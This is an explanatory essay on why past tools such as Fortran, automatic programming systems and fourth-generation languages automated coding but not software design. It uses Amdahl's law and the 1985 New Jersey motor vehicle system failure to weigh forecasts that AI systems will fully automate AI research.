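# What past failures to automate software design imply for forecasts of automated AI research

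## The stages of software work and the arithmetic of bottlenecks

Since the 1950s, engineers and vendors have promised that new tools would let people produce software with few or no programmers. The first compilers were called "automatic programming". Database languages, design tools, spreadsheets and code generators followed over the next five decades. Most of these tools reduced the work of coding, but people still had to decide what a program should do, how to divide it into parts and whether the result was right.

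AI systems now do most of the coding at some of the companies that build them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code entering the company's codebase as of May 2026. Claude's share of AI R&D, the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, is smaller. Campbell (2026) reported the company's figure of 26% that September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Some forecasters expect AI systems eventually to do all AI R&D. Past tools give some reason to doubt this, because they repeatedly automated coding without automating software design. Should forecasters expect the automation of AI research to stall at the same point?

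Much depends on which parts of the work a tool speeds up, and on how large those parts are beside the rest.

### A payroll system, stage by stage

Suppose a company with 3,000 employees wants a program to run its payroll. The work begins with requirements, which are what the users and owners need the system to do and under what conditions. The finance director wants everyone paid correctly on the last Friday of the month. The payroll clerks know many more details, such as that one depot pays a cold-weather allowance and that anyone hired after the twentieth gets a first payment by hand. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot fully state.

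A specification turns the requirements into statements precise enough to build from or test against. "Pay overtime" becomes "pay one and a half times the hourly rate for every hour beyond forty in a week". Then someone has to decide when the week begins, which week a Sunday night shift belongs to, and whether to round each shift or only the total.

Architecture is the division of the system into parts, together with the hard-to-change decisions about how those parts interact. A careful team keeps the tax rates in a separate table, so that a new rate means changing one entry. If the team instead writes the rates into the pay calculation in forty places, it discovers the mistake when the tax law changes and all forty need editing. Requirements, specification and architecture together make up software design in the broad sense.

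The next stage is coding, in which someone writes the instructions that carry out the specification. Testing follows, first on the separate components and then on the whole system. A test that compares the program with its specification will catch a wrong rounding rule, but not a cold-weather allowance missing from the specification itself. The depot's staff discover that error when they open their pay slips.

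Maintenance continues for as long as the program is in use. Tax law changes, the company buys a competitor with different pay grades, or the old computer goes out of production, and each time the team repeats the earlier stages on a smaller scale. The stages also overlap during the first build, because coders keep finding questions that the specification doesn't cover.

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) distinguished essential from accidental difficulty in software work. Essential difficulty is inherent in the concepts a program must embody, while accidental difficulty comes from the tools and notations of the day.

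The Sunday night shift is an essential difficulty because a payroll program in any language has to assign those hours to a week. A programmer of the early 1950s also had to choose which part of the machine would hold the number of hours. That difficulty was accidental, in Aristotle's sense of "incidental". The two kinds of difficulty do not divide neatly by stage. Brooks observed in an earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), that the gaps and contradictions in people's ideas "become clear only during implementation". A coder who stops to ask about the Sunday shift is doing design work during coding hours. If a tool takes over the coding, a person or a program still has to notice such questions.

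### The loop of AI research

AI R&D has stages too, though they form a loop. Owen interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), and they described their work as a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results. One task Owen discussed with them involves sparse attention and makes a convenient example. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each word in a text to the others. Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the others, which saves computation but may reduce accuracy.

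First, someone has to decide whether sparse attention is worth trying, given what else the team could do with its time and chips. Skill at such choices is called research taste. Next, the team designs an experiment: it picks a model, training data and a version with ordinary attention to compare against, and decides what result would count as a success. Then someone implements the experiment. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month coding variants of sparse attention.

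The experiment then has to run on specialized chips, which are expensive and in demand from other teams. Running it also takes work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt at a full list of the tasks in AI research, includes watching training runs for problems, restoring them when they go wrong and keeping large clusters of machines working. A payroll project has no step on this scale between writing the code and seeing what it does.

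When the results come in, the team has to interpret them. If the sparse version does badly, the idea may be poor or the code may have a bug. One of Owen's interviewees asked whether, after an AI agent reported a failed experiment, one would conclude that the method does not work or that the agent made a mistake. Last, the team decides whether to drop the idea, repair the experiment or repeat it on a larger model. Small experiments are an imperfect guide to that decision. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, another set of interviews with AI researchers, reports that some new algorithms work at large scales but not at small ones.

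Others divide the loop differently. Anthropic divides the building of a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Epoch AI has six categories and more than sixty tasks. *EXP-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents built from 51 published papers, scores them on four phases (design, implementation, execution and conclusion), none of which includes choosing the question. The choice of categories matters because people can easily mistake a high score on one stage for progress on the whole loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the existing tests of AI systems on AI R&D mostly covered software engineering.

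### Amdahl's law

The standard analysis of how much it helps to speed up one stage and leave the others alone comes from computer hardware. In 1967 Gene Amdahl of IBM argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* against the idea that the future lay in linking many processors together. He pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were for managing data, which seemed to have to happen one step at a time. Programmers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Extra processors could therefore raise a machine's output five to seven times at most, however many were added.

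The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Let a whole job take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of that time that goes on the part a new tool accelerates. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. If the tool makes its part *s* times faster, that part now takes *p*/*s*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

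As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* shrinks to nothing and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). The part left alone sets the ceiling.

For software, we can estimate *p* from a rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month*, which Brooks had used for some years to schedule projects: one third of the time for planning, one sixth for coding, one quarter for testing components and early versions of the system, and one quarter for testing the complete system. On a twelve-month payroll project, that means four months of planning, two of coding and six of testing. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the two months to about six days, and the project takes 10.2 months. If coding were instantaneous, the project would still take ten months, so the most that faster coding alone can achieve is a speed-up of 12/10, or 1.2.

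Brooks's fractions are one experienced manager's guide, and they leave out maintenance. He did check the testing half against other people's projects, and found that most had spent half the schedule on testing, though few had planned to. O'Reilly's *What schedules look like* has a different rule, with a third of the schedule each for design, coding and testing. Under that rule, a project would go 1.5 times as fast if coding took no time. That is more than the 1.2 times under Brooks's fractions, but still far from producing software without programmers.

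Larger shares give larger ceilings, but slowly at first:

| Share of the work accelerated (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (coding, in Brooks's schedule) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 2/3 (coding and all testing, in Brooks's schedule) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If a tool speeds up half of the work, the whole job can get at most twice as fast. If it speeds up nine tenths, the limit is ten times as fast, but a tool that does that share ten times faster speeds up the whole job only about 5.3 times. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks used the same arithmetic to argue that removing all accidental difficulty could not make programmers ten times as productive unless that difficulty took up more than nine tenths of all effort. This argument underlies his forecast that no single invention would bring a tenfold gain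 in productivity within a decade.

The same calculation applies to research, where the value of *p* was in dispute from the start. Owen asked the eight researchers what would happen if an AI system could carry out well-defined experiments such as the one on sparse attention. One thought it would automate 60% of their time, which caps the speedup at 2.5. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", which caps it barely above 1. The interviewees generally described planning and forming hypotheses as quick, and coding and debugging as slow, so the implementation share of research may be well above Brooks's sixth. Eight people's impressions from 2024 are not enough to settle the number. A researcher's working hours also differ from the length of a project. If training runs fill three months of a twelve-month project and cannot go any faster, a team that did everything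 else instantly would finish only four times faster.

### When the mix of work changes

All of these ceilings assume that the job and the mix of work within it stay the same. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) showed how badly this assumption can fail. A group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs, with sequential shares between 0.4% and 0.8%, on a machine with 1,024 processors. By Amdahl's formula, the machine should have run them about 110 to 200 times faster than a single processor, but the group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

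Amdahl's formula gives the time saved on a problem of fixed size. But scientists with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem, such as a finer simulation, and the sequential parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow with it. Gustafson therefore measured how much more work the machine did in the same time. If the payroll team keeps its twelve-month schedule and codes ten times faster during the two coding months, it produces code that would once have taken twenty months to write. Its total output is then 2.5 times what it was, compared with the 1.18-fold speedup given by Amdahl's formula.

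Unlike loading a simulation, writing more code creates more to test, and the extra code may not be worth having. Anthropic has run into both problems. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck, so faster coding has added to the work that people still do.

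The slow part of a project can also shrink. When code is quick to write, a team building payroll software can make three rough versions in a week and get the clerks' feedback on them, which may replace a month or two of planning meetings. Buyers can also reduce the work by changing what they ask for. Brooks recalled that the owner of a two-million-dollar computer in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a payroll program made to fit the company. By 1986 the owner of a $50,000 office machine bought a standard package and changed the company's payroll procedure to suit it. Much of the requirements work disappeared without anyone automating it. In AI research, better-designed experiments might similarly yield more from each hour of computing time. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law to forecast has to argue separately that the slow part will not shrink.

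### What forecasters claim

Forecasts of automated AI research are about the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress goes with AI help than without it. In the more modest forecasts, AI systems do most of the work while people choose directions and judge results. The researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labor might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but they were very uncertain. In the bolder forecasts, AI systems do all the work, including choosing the questions. According to Epoch AI, many experts think this would speed up progress massively. One version is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

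The bolder forecasters expect the share of research that needs people to fall to zero. Under Amdahl's law, human work would then no longer limit the speedup, and the pace of research would depend on the chips and on how much the AI systems could learn from each experiment.

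## Automatic programming: from Fortran to the Programmer's Apprentice

The first tools called automatic programming worked. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote almost everything in the machine's own instructions or in a thin notation for them, and kept track of which memory cell held which number. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that to many programmers in 1954 "automatic programming" meant using short names for instructions and memory cells. An assembler, which turns those names back into numbers, counted. So did programs that made a computer imitate a more convenient one, though this usually made it run five or ten times slower.

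Backus recalled that some promoters credited their systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what users wanted, when a closer look often showed that the systems performed clerical tasks clumsily. Such publicity bred distrust, and experience with slow systems had convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming.

### Fortran

John Backus proposed Fortran to his managers at IBM in late 1953, largely because programming was expensive. A computer center usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three quarters of the cost of running the center. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) described the hope that IBM's 704 computer could "code problems for itself" as well as human coders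 did, but without their errors.

A Fortran programmer could write `PAY = RATE*HOURS`, and the compiler translated this into machine instructions to fetch the two numbers, multiply them and store the result. Tables were harder to handle efficiently. To add up a table of hours worked, with a row for each employee and a column for each day, a program has to find each entry in memory. The simplest way is to calculate the entry's place from its row and column numbers, which takes a multiplication every time. A good coder would notice that each entry lay a fixed distance from the last one, and would add that distance instead. The Fortran compiler analyzed the loops in a program to find where it could take the same shortcut. Backus recalled that the compiler's output often astonished the team because it rearranged calculations in ways they would not have thought of.

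IBM released the Fortran compiler in April 1957. Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that more than half of 26 surveyed sites with an IBM 704 used Fortran for most of their problems. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as without it.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the overall saving. Backus put programming and debugging at half to three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem in the older notation. If Fortran cut that part to a quarter of its former cost, the total cost fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. That is well above the factor of 1.2 that Brooks's schedule allows for faster coding, because scientific computing in the 1950s involved more coding and debugging that a tool could remove.

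In its preliminary report of 1954, the Fortran team predicted that the language "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. The first version was weak at catching even syntax errors, and programmers still had to work out the method of solution. In one of Backus's examples from 1958, a program finds a root of a quadratic equation using a formula that the programmer typed in and that the compiler could not have found from the equation.

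*Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) observed that nobody would by then have called a compiler automatic programming. It still judged Fortran to be arguably a greater step forward than anything since, because it let many more scientists use computers without hiring a programmer. For those scientists, Fortran had largely fulfilled the old promise of automatic programming.

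The computer scientist David Parnas was more critical of the name "automatic programming". In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the software for the "Star Wars" missile defense program, and he explained why in essays that became *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Brooks quotes Parnas's remark that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available". Parnas argued that in most cases the user still has to specify the method of solution and not just the problem.

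The remark fits Fortran well, and it also suggests a bias in the historical record. If people stop calling a tool "automatic programming" once it works, the projects still called that will mostly be ones that don't work. A forecaster who counts only those projects will underestimate how much of programming people have automated.

### From a statement of the problem to a program

From the late 1960s, researchers tried to meet Parnas's standard by having the computer find the method. Rich and Waters called the popular version of this goal the "cocktail party" description. In it, an end user who knows only the application, such as accounting, writes a brief requirement, and a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program. The system would be end-user oriented, general purpose and fully automatic.

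Rich and Waters illustrated the main research methods with the small problem of reading a base-8 number from text and returning its value. Given "132", the program should return 1×64 + 3×8 + 2, or 90.

In deductive synthesis, the user writes a logical statement of how the output must relate to the input. The system then tries to prove that a suitable output exists for every permitted input. If the proof shows how to find the output, its steps can serve as a program. Two groups were using theorem provers this way by 1969. But many rules of inference apply at each step, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The systems could prove only fairly simple theorems unless someone guided them, and Rich and Waters pointed out that users who want to avoid programming probably want to avoid theorem proving too. The logical statement was another obstacle. Even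 for the base-8 problem, it fills several lines with nested symbols, and a reader would struggle to confirm that it describes a base-8 number.

Program transformation begins with a short, clear but slow program. The system repeatedly looks for a pattern in the program, checks that certain conditions hold, and replaces the matching part with equivalent code. In the base-8 example, the first version makes a list of the digits multiplied by powers of 8 (64, 24 and 2) and then adds up the list. One set of transformations turns these steps into two loops. Another merges the loops, so the program no longer needs the list. Finally, a transformation called Horner's rule removes the powers, so the program instead multiplies its running total by 8 and adds the next digit, going from 1 to 11 to 90.

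The example looks easy because Rich and Waters chose each transformation. A real system had many to choose from at every step, and some would have been dead ends. For example, counting the digits once before the loop, to avoid repeated work, would have prevented the later use of Horner's rule. Researchers therefore had to restrict the transformations or ask the user which to apply. As of 1992, the systems that relied on users' advice had not been used outside the laboratory, although compilers contained more limited versions of the technique.

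Feather's group at the University of Southern California had designed a specification language, Gist, and was trying to turn Gist specifications into programs. In *Specification and Transformation*, Feather (1984) called this process "automated, not automatic". The group's techniques did not cover every case, and the software lagged behind the techniques. The best choice for one part of a program could depend on the choices made for other parts, and the resulting code often needed tidying that no automatic simplifier could do. Better tools might have solved these problems. But Feather also noted that trying to build a program could reveal reasons to change the specification, and someone would then have to decide what the system should do instead.

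The specifications were hard to read, although the group had modeled Gist on expressions in ordinary language such as "the last message I received". One member wrote a program that paraphrased Gist in English, and it helped even experienced users find mistakes in their specifications.

### The cash machine

Even a system that could turn any specification into a good program would need someone to supply the specification. Rich and Waters used the example of a cash machine to show how much a short specification leaves out. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and selects an amount, and the machine pays out the money. Most people would understand this at once, but a program could follow it exactly and still pay out cash from an empty account, because the description doesn't mention checking the balance.

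Rich and Waters listed many other gaps, including what appears on each screen, how the customer chooses between accounts, how quickly the machine must respond, and what it should do about a card that someone has tampered with. If the machine checks passwords against a central file, the requirement must also cover how the bank protects that file from its own staff. A complete requirement would cover every possible error by the customer, the machine, the central computer and the telephone lines. The bank also wants a program that is efficient, easy to modify, cheap and finished soon. These aims conflict, and it is hard to state in advance how much of one to give up for another.

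People often compare requirements to contracts, but Rich and Waters argued that even contracts do not settle everything in advance. A party acting in bad faith can nearly always cheat while keeping to the letter of the agreement, and no practical amount of extra text will prevent it. Contracts work when both sides try to achieve what the other evidently wants. A programming system would likewise have to fill gaps in the requirements with reasonable assumptions and tell the user what it had assumed.

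This argument does not show that automation is impossible, because human programmers also work from incomplete requirements. They manage by asking questions and showing people early versions. Rich and Waters expected automatic systems to work the same way, with users changing their requirements as they saw results. But they ruled out the cocktail-party picture, in which the user writes one request and the system delivers a finished program.

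### Why a short request needs an expert listener

A system has to know the field to make reasonable assumptions. Rich and Waters held that a person can describe something briefly only to a listener who knows at least as much about the subject. A manager at a large company might ask for a new accounting system in a sentence or two. An accounting expert expands this into detailed requirements, a systems analyst who understands both accounting and software turns those into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with someone who knows nothing about accounting.

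Barstow (1984) reached a similar view in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* from studying real programs. Barstow worked at the research laboratory of the oil services company Schlumberger, whose programs used instrument readings to estimate what lay around a borehole. Each program was 50 to 200 pages of Fortran. Only about a quarter of the calculating code implemented the central equations. The rest dealt with special situations, such as a result in which water filled more than 100% of the available space in the rock. Barstow concluded that the difficulty came from the amount of knowledge in the programs rather than from designing algorithms, the focus of most research on automatic programming.

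In one of Barstow's examples, a program has to solve seven equations in seven unknowns. A system with only mathematical knowledge could write code that correctly solves them all together. But a specialist would know that two of the equations are rough approximations, and would first work out the solid part of the rock from the more reliable measurements, which would give a better account of the rock.

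A general-purpose system for end users would therefore need expert knowledge of every field its users worked in. Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was close to this, so they concluded that a system could have at most two of the three cocktail-party features. Designers of very high level languages built tools for programmers instead of end users. Others built fully automatic systems for end users, but limited each to one narrow field. Still others built assistants, which worked in many fields but needed a person to guide them.

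They based the limit on a judgment about the technology of 1992. A system with expert knowledge of most fields would not face the same choice. It would still receive incomplete requirements, because people would still leave things out of their requests.

### The Programmer's Apprentice

Rich and Waters chose to build an assistant, the Programmer's Apprentice, at MIT. It relied on what they called clichés, which are standard combinations of elements that experienced programmers reuse. One cliché was a report program that prints a title page, goes through a list of items and starts a new page when the current one is full.

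KBEmacs, a part of the project, used clichés to write code. In the main example, a programmer wanted a report of the repairs made to a piece of equipment, and typed five commands. The programmer first asked for a simple report with a given name, then used three commands to tell the system to go through the units and their repairs, to ask the user which unit to report on, and to use a certain title. The last command removed the summary at the end.

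KBEmacs looked up the report cliché, which had seven slots. It filled some with the programmer's choices and worked out the others, for instance by giving the output file a standard name and calculating how many lines would fit on a page. It then produced 55 lines of Ada, a programming language the US Defense Department had adopted as a standard. The code included page headings and an error message for invalid unit numbers, neither of which the programmer had mentioned. But the programmer had decided what the report was for and what it should contain, and had to know which clichés to ask for.

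The Requirements Apprentice, another part of the project, worked on an earlier stage, helping an analyst turn informal requirements into formal ones. Rich and Waters demonstrated it on a published test problem, a database for a university library. The system started with no information about libraries, but it had a cliché for a "repository", which has items, users and staff.

The analyst told the system that a library is a repository of books and that each book has a title, an author and a unique ISBN (the number publishers use to identify a book). The analyst then described checking a book out and defined checking in as the reverse, from which the system deduced most of what checking in involves. Next, the analyst introduced two ways to remove books permanently. "Unshelf" removed one book, and "unshelf all" removed every book with a given ISBN.

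The system then reported a conflict. If each ISBN can belong to only one book, the two operations do the same thing. The analyst realized that "book" had been standing for both a published title and a physical copy of it. The original test problem contained the same confusion. To fix it, the analyst introduced the term "copy of book". The system went through the earlier statements containing "book", asked which of them should change, and updated its conclusions to match.

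This is a small but real case of a machine helping with design. The system found a contradiction in the requirements before anyone had written code, and the analyst worked out what had gone wrong and what the library needed. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one demonstration on a known problem, with suitable clichés already in place. When the analyst asked for an explanation of the conflict, the system printed a chain of reasoning too long to be useful, and even the list of its premises had more than twenty entries.

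Both parts of the Apprentice remained demonstrations. Rich and Waters reported in 1992 that academic research on automatic programming had not yet had much effect on commercial products. The main exception was a group of very high-level languages for building prototypes, but Rich and Waters doubted that more than a hundred sites used them.

### The Air Force's assistant

The US Air Force wanted an assistant for far larger projects. Its laboratory in Rome, New York, had first considered an expert system that would diagnose faults in software. According to *Summary of KBSA-5*, a 1990 conference report by White and Hoebel, the laboratory judged this impossible because so little knowledge about software had been formalized.

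In response, *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham et al., 1983) proposed collecting the knowledge while people worked. The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant (KBSA) would record every decision in a project and the reasons for it. The main aim was to change how programmers maintain software. They usually repair the finished code, where earlier attempts to make it faster have scattered and obscured the original ideas. With KBSA, they would change the specification instead, and the system would repeat the steps that had produced the old code, with small adjustments, to produce the new code.

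If the tax law changed, the programmers of a payroll system would then edit the tax rule in the specification and let the assistant rebuild the program. Green and colleagues had bigger systems in mind, with more than a million instructions and over a hundred programmers working for several years. A later description of the project, *A knowledge-based approach to software development*, promised "orders of magnitude improvement in productivity and quality".

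Andersen Consulting worked on a prototype from 1992 to 1997. In their final report, *Knowledge-Based Software Assistant Advanced Development Model*, Faris, Benner and colleagues (1998) judged that it could support one to four developers writing 50,000 lines of code. The Air Force's contract required no more than that, so the prototype did not miss its target, but the target had become much smaller since 1983.

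The emphasis had also shifted. Faris and colleagues considered the prototype most innovative in linking discussions to designs, guiding people through their tasks, making routine changes to design models and checking work automatically. For example, a developer could turn a phrase from a requirements document into a design element, and the system would keep the two linked. They did not include rebuilding code from a changed specification, which had been the central idea of the 1983 proposal, among these innovations.

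### Where generators worked

Systems for narrow fields had more success. Brooks, who was generally skeptical of automatic programming, acknowledged that generators were routinely used to produce sorting programs, and that some systems could choose a method for solving a differential equation and write the program. He considered these cases favorable because a few parameters describe the problem, many methods of solving it are known, and extensive analysis has produced explicit rules for choosing among them.

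Sorting meets these conditions well. A user can specify the number of records, their length and the field to sort by. Textbooks describe many sorting methods and explain when to use each, so a generator can choose one by rule. The payroll system fits the conditions less well. No short list of numbers describes a company's allowances and exceptions, and no established rule determines which week a Sunday night shift belongs to. Brooks found it hard to see how the technique could extend to ordinary software.

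Even a well-chosen field could prove too narrow. Barstow's group built a generator called φ0 for specialists who wanted to test new equations against data from oil wells. They entered the equations through menus and diagrams, using the symbols of their field. One example had four equations and six unknowns, so once instruments had measured two of the unknowns, the equations determined the other four. φ0 put the equations in an order that let a computer solve them one at a time, and wrote the result as a program in Fortran or another language.

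φ0 never came into wide use. It could handle only equations, but the specialists also wanted to specify that one step should follow another, or that a step should apply only under certain conditions. Barstow concluded that such a system needs either a wider scope or a convenient way to combine its output with handwritten code.

Rich and Waters called tools for searching databases perhaps the greatest commercial success of automatic programming. People without programming training could use them to retrieve records and design their own reports. The tools had taken over completely in simple applications but were not suitable for complex ones.

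## Fourth-generation languages: the New Jersey motor vehicle system

The database tools that Rich and Waters singled out as a success were part of a wider group called fourth-generation languages, or 4GLs. A 4GL is usually tied to a database. Users specify the screens, reports and queries they want, and the system supplies the procedure. The name distinguished these languages from third-generation languages such as Fortran and COBOL, which was the usual language of business programming from the 1960s on.

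James Martin, a computing consultant who had worked for IBM, summarized the promise of 4GLs in the title of his 1982 book, *Application Development Without Programmers*. He argued that demand for applications was growing much faster than the supply of programmers, so users and business analysts would have to build many applications themselves.

Between 1983 and 1985, consultants used a 4GL to build New Jersey's statewide system for drivers' licenses and vehicle registrations, a much larger task than producing an office report. It produced correct licenses and registrations, but so slowly that the state fell 1.4 million transactions behind.

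### One report in two languages

Suppose the payroll manager wants the total overtime at each depot in March. In FOCUS, a 4GL of the period, the request would look roughly like this:

```
TABLE FILE PAYROLL
SUM OVERTIME
BY DEPOT
IF MONTH EQ 'MARCH'
END
```

A COBOL programmer would have to spell out the procedure:

1. Describe the layout of a payroll record, field by field, and the layout of each line in the report.
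2. Sort the records by depot.
3. Read the records one at a time and skip any that are not from March.
4. Add the overtime in each remaining record to a running total.
5. When the depot changes, print the total for the previous depot and set the running total back to zero.
6. Count the printed lines, and start a new page with fresh headings when the page is full.
7. After the last record, print the total for the last depot, which step 5 misses because no other depot follows it.

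The program could easily run to a hundred lines. Most business reports need the same steps, so a 4GL can supply those lines, much as KBEmacs could fill in its report cliché. Someone who has never programmed could learn to write the short 4GL version in an afternoon.

However, the request only works if someone has already set up a payroll database with fields for depots and overtime, and decided which hours count as overtime. If the database puts the Sunday night shift in the wrong week, the report will be wrong in either language. The market research firm INPUT reported in its *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985) that companies that wanted quick reports for managers often had to restructure their data files first, and that even then the data were frequently too poor to use.

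The request also leaves out how to find the March records. The computer could read the whole file or use an index that lists where each month's records are. A COBOL programmer makes that choice and can spend a week improving it, while a 4GL makes it by rule. For a report that runs once a month, a few wasted minutes of computer time cost much less than a programmer's day. But the same waste matters a great deal in a program that hundreds of clerks use all day.

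### How much time a 4GL saved

According to INPUT, a 4GL was usually said to cut development time to a fifth of what COBOL needed. Such comparisons are hard to make fairly. INPUT generally assumed that the best programmers were 30 times as productive as the worst, so a fivefold difference between two projects might come from the programmers instead of the languages.

Even if the figure is right, the overall saving was modest. According to INPUT, the gains came mainly in programming and testing, which made up about 15% of an application's lifetime cost. If a 4GL cuts that 15% to 3%, the total cost falls by 12%, or by a factor of about 1.14. Brooks's schedule gives coding and testing a far larger share but leaves out maintenance.

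The 12% figure may be too low, since a shorter program can also be easier to change later. It also leaves out the benefit of reports that people could produce with a 4GL but would not have paid a COBOL programmer to write. Still, most of the cost lay outside programming and testing, and integrated CASE tools were a later attempt to reduce more of that cost.

### The contract

New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles originally planned to replace its system over about four years. Under a $700,000 contract from January 1983, the state's own computing office would have managed the work, using outside programmers and advice from the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse. Officials then decided to speed the project up and hand nearly all of it to Price Waterhouse.

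The state approved the new arrangement in July 1983 without asking for competing bids, and the two sides signed a contract that November for at most $6.5 million. According to the Asbury Park Press's *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985), the division's acting director, Robert Kline, explained that the state had needed the system quickly to carry out new motor insurance laws.

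Price Waterhouse chose to write the system in IDEAL, a 4GL from the software company Applied Data Research. Joseph Farrelly, Applied Data Research's director of research and development, told the New Jersey Assembly that more than 600 customers had installed it (*Public Hearing before Assembly Law, Public Safety & Defense Committee*, 1985). The state's computing office already used the company's database and bought IDEAL in August 1983.

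The main system covered licensing, registration, violations and accounting. Price Waterhouse installed it in ten steps, from licensing in January 1985 to the last piece on June 24. The requirements kept changing during the work. Around mid-1984, for instance, the legislature decided that the division would have to issue boat titles from 1985, so the state paid extra to add them to the system. Such changes cost around $700,000.

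By July the whole system was in place, and it was far too slow. INPUT reported that responses took more than five minutes, instead of the specified five seconds, with only a fifth of the terminals connected. Operators could not keep up even with overtime. Many drivers' valid registrations were not yet in the database, so a police officer who stopped one of these drivers would see an outdated record. The committee's chairman, also a municipal prosecutor, said judges were dismissing cases because driving records arrived too late.

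### Who knew about the limits

The hearings in September and October 1985 dealt largely with when people had learned that IDEAL might be too slow, and the witnesses gave four different dates.

The earliest warning came from Robert Meybohm, who ran the state's computing office for a time in 1984. He told the New Jersey Assembly hearing that the office's technicians had experimented with IDEAL that spring and found that it used more computing resources than other languages for the same task. The office's data center also served the state police and the courts, and had to run day and night. Meybohm considered IDEAL too immature for the data center, and recalled warning both Kline and William Driscoll, the Price Waterhouse partner in charge, in about May or June, though not in writing. By his account, Driscoll replied that new releases of IDEAL would fix the problems before the system went live,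 and that the risk was prudent.

Farrelly said Applied Data Research first gave advice in late September 1984. The company suggested using IDEAL for most of the system and COBOL for the small part that would handle most of the traffic, a common way to build large systems. John Singel, the technical partner for Price Waterhouse, remembered a much vaguer remark in late October or early November, when an engineer from Applied Data Research said the system might respond slowly with many terminals. The engineer had seen trouble on another project at around 80 terminals, though on a smaller computer. By then Price Waterhouse had finished about half the programs and started at least another quarter.

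The remark prompted Singel's team to bring forward a test under heavy load. Clerks stopped their normal work at three in the afternoon and stayed until eight, entering transactions as fast as they could. Over several tests, the team increased the number of terminals from 40 to about 150. Singel described the first results as fair, and said the system ran well once the team had fixed some problems with the test equipment. Signing on remained slow, but the team didn't treat this as urgent because clerks would sign on only once a day.

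Meybohm watched one test in the same series and reached a different conclusion. The system created licenses and registrations properly, but it handled fewer than 10% of the transactions within ten seconds. The computing office's usual goal was under five seconds. Meybohm was quoting from memory and warned the committee to rely on the written results.

Part of the disagreement may come from people looking for different things. Singel's team wanted to know whether the system could process a day's transactions, and in at least one test it handled close to the expected volume. The team used the results to project how many terminals the system could support. IDEAL later turned out to be much more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the number of transactions, which Singel called unusual.

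At a meeting in December, officials asked Applied Data Research whether IDEAL would handle the full load. Farrelly said the company had declined to give a definite answer. The company first put its advice about COBOL in writing on February 19, 1985, when the first part of the system was already running and most of the programming was done. The letter went to the state's computing office, which was the company's customer but did not run the project.

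Kline testified that until July 1985 nobody in the Division of Motor Vehicles knew the system would fail. This conflicts, perhaps only partly, with the account of Meybohm, who described warning of a risk rather than predicting a failure. A senior state lawyer who reviewed the files wrote that they contained no advice that IDEAL suited only part of the system. But the February letter, which was among those files, recommended COBOL for "some critical programs".

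The affair led to two official reports. The New Jersey Assembly issued its *Report on the investigation into the contract* (1986) in January, and the State Commission of Investigation issued its *Report of the State of New Jersey Commission of Investigation* (1986) in June.

### Rewriting the heavy programs

Price Waterhouse accepted responsibility for the repairs. By October 1985 it had rewritten two major programs in COBOL, the ones that updated the registration and title records, and about 20 people were working on the other overnight programs. Police queries had searched only the database, so the state's computing office built a temporary link that let police search the backlog as well.

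Price Waterhouse planned to replace only some of the programs. Singel told the New Jersey Assembly committee that if the system had 100 overnight programs, about six of them would use 90% of the computer's time. The numbers were a rule of thumb, but they show why the team started with the programs that used the most time. If rewriting those six in COBOL made them five times faster, the total running time would fall to 28% of what it was. Rewriting the other 94 so that they took no time at all would save only 10%.

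Singel wanted to leave many of the lighter programs in IDEAL because they were easier to maintain and change. This was close to the mix that Applied Data Research said it had recommended a year earlier.

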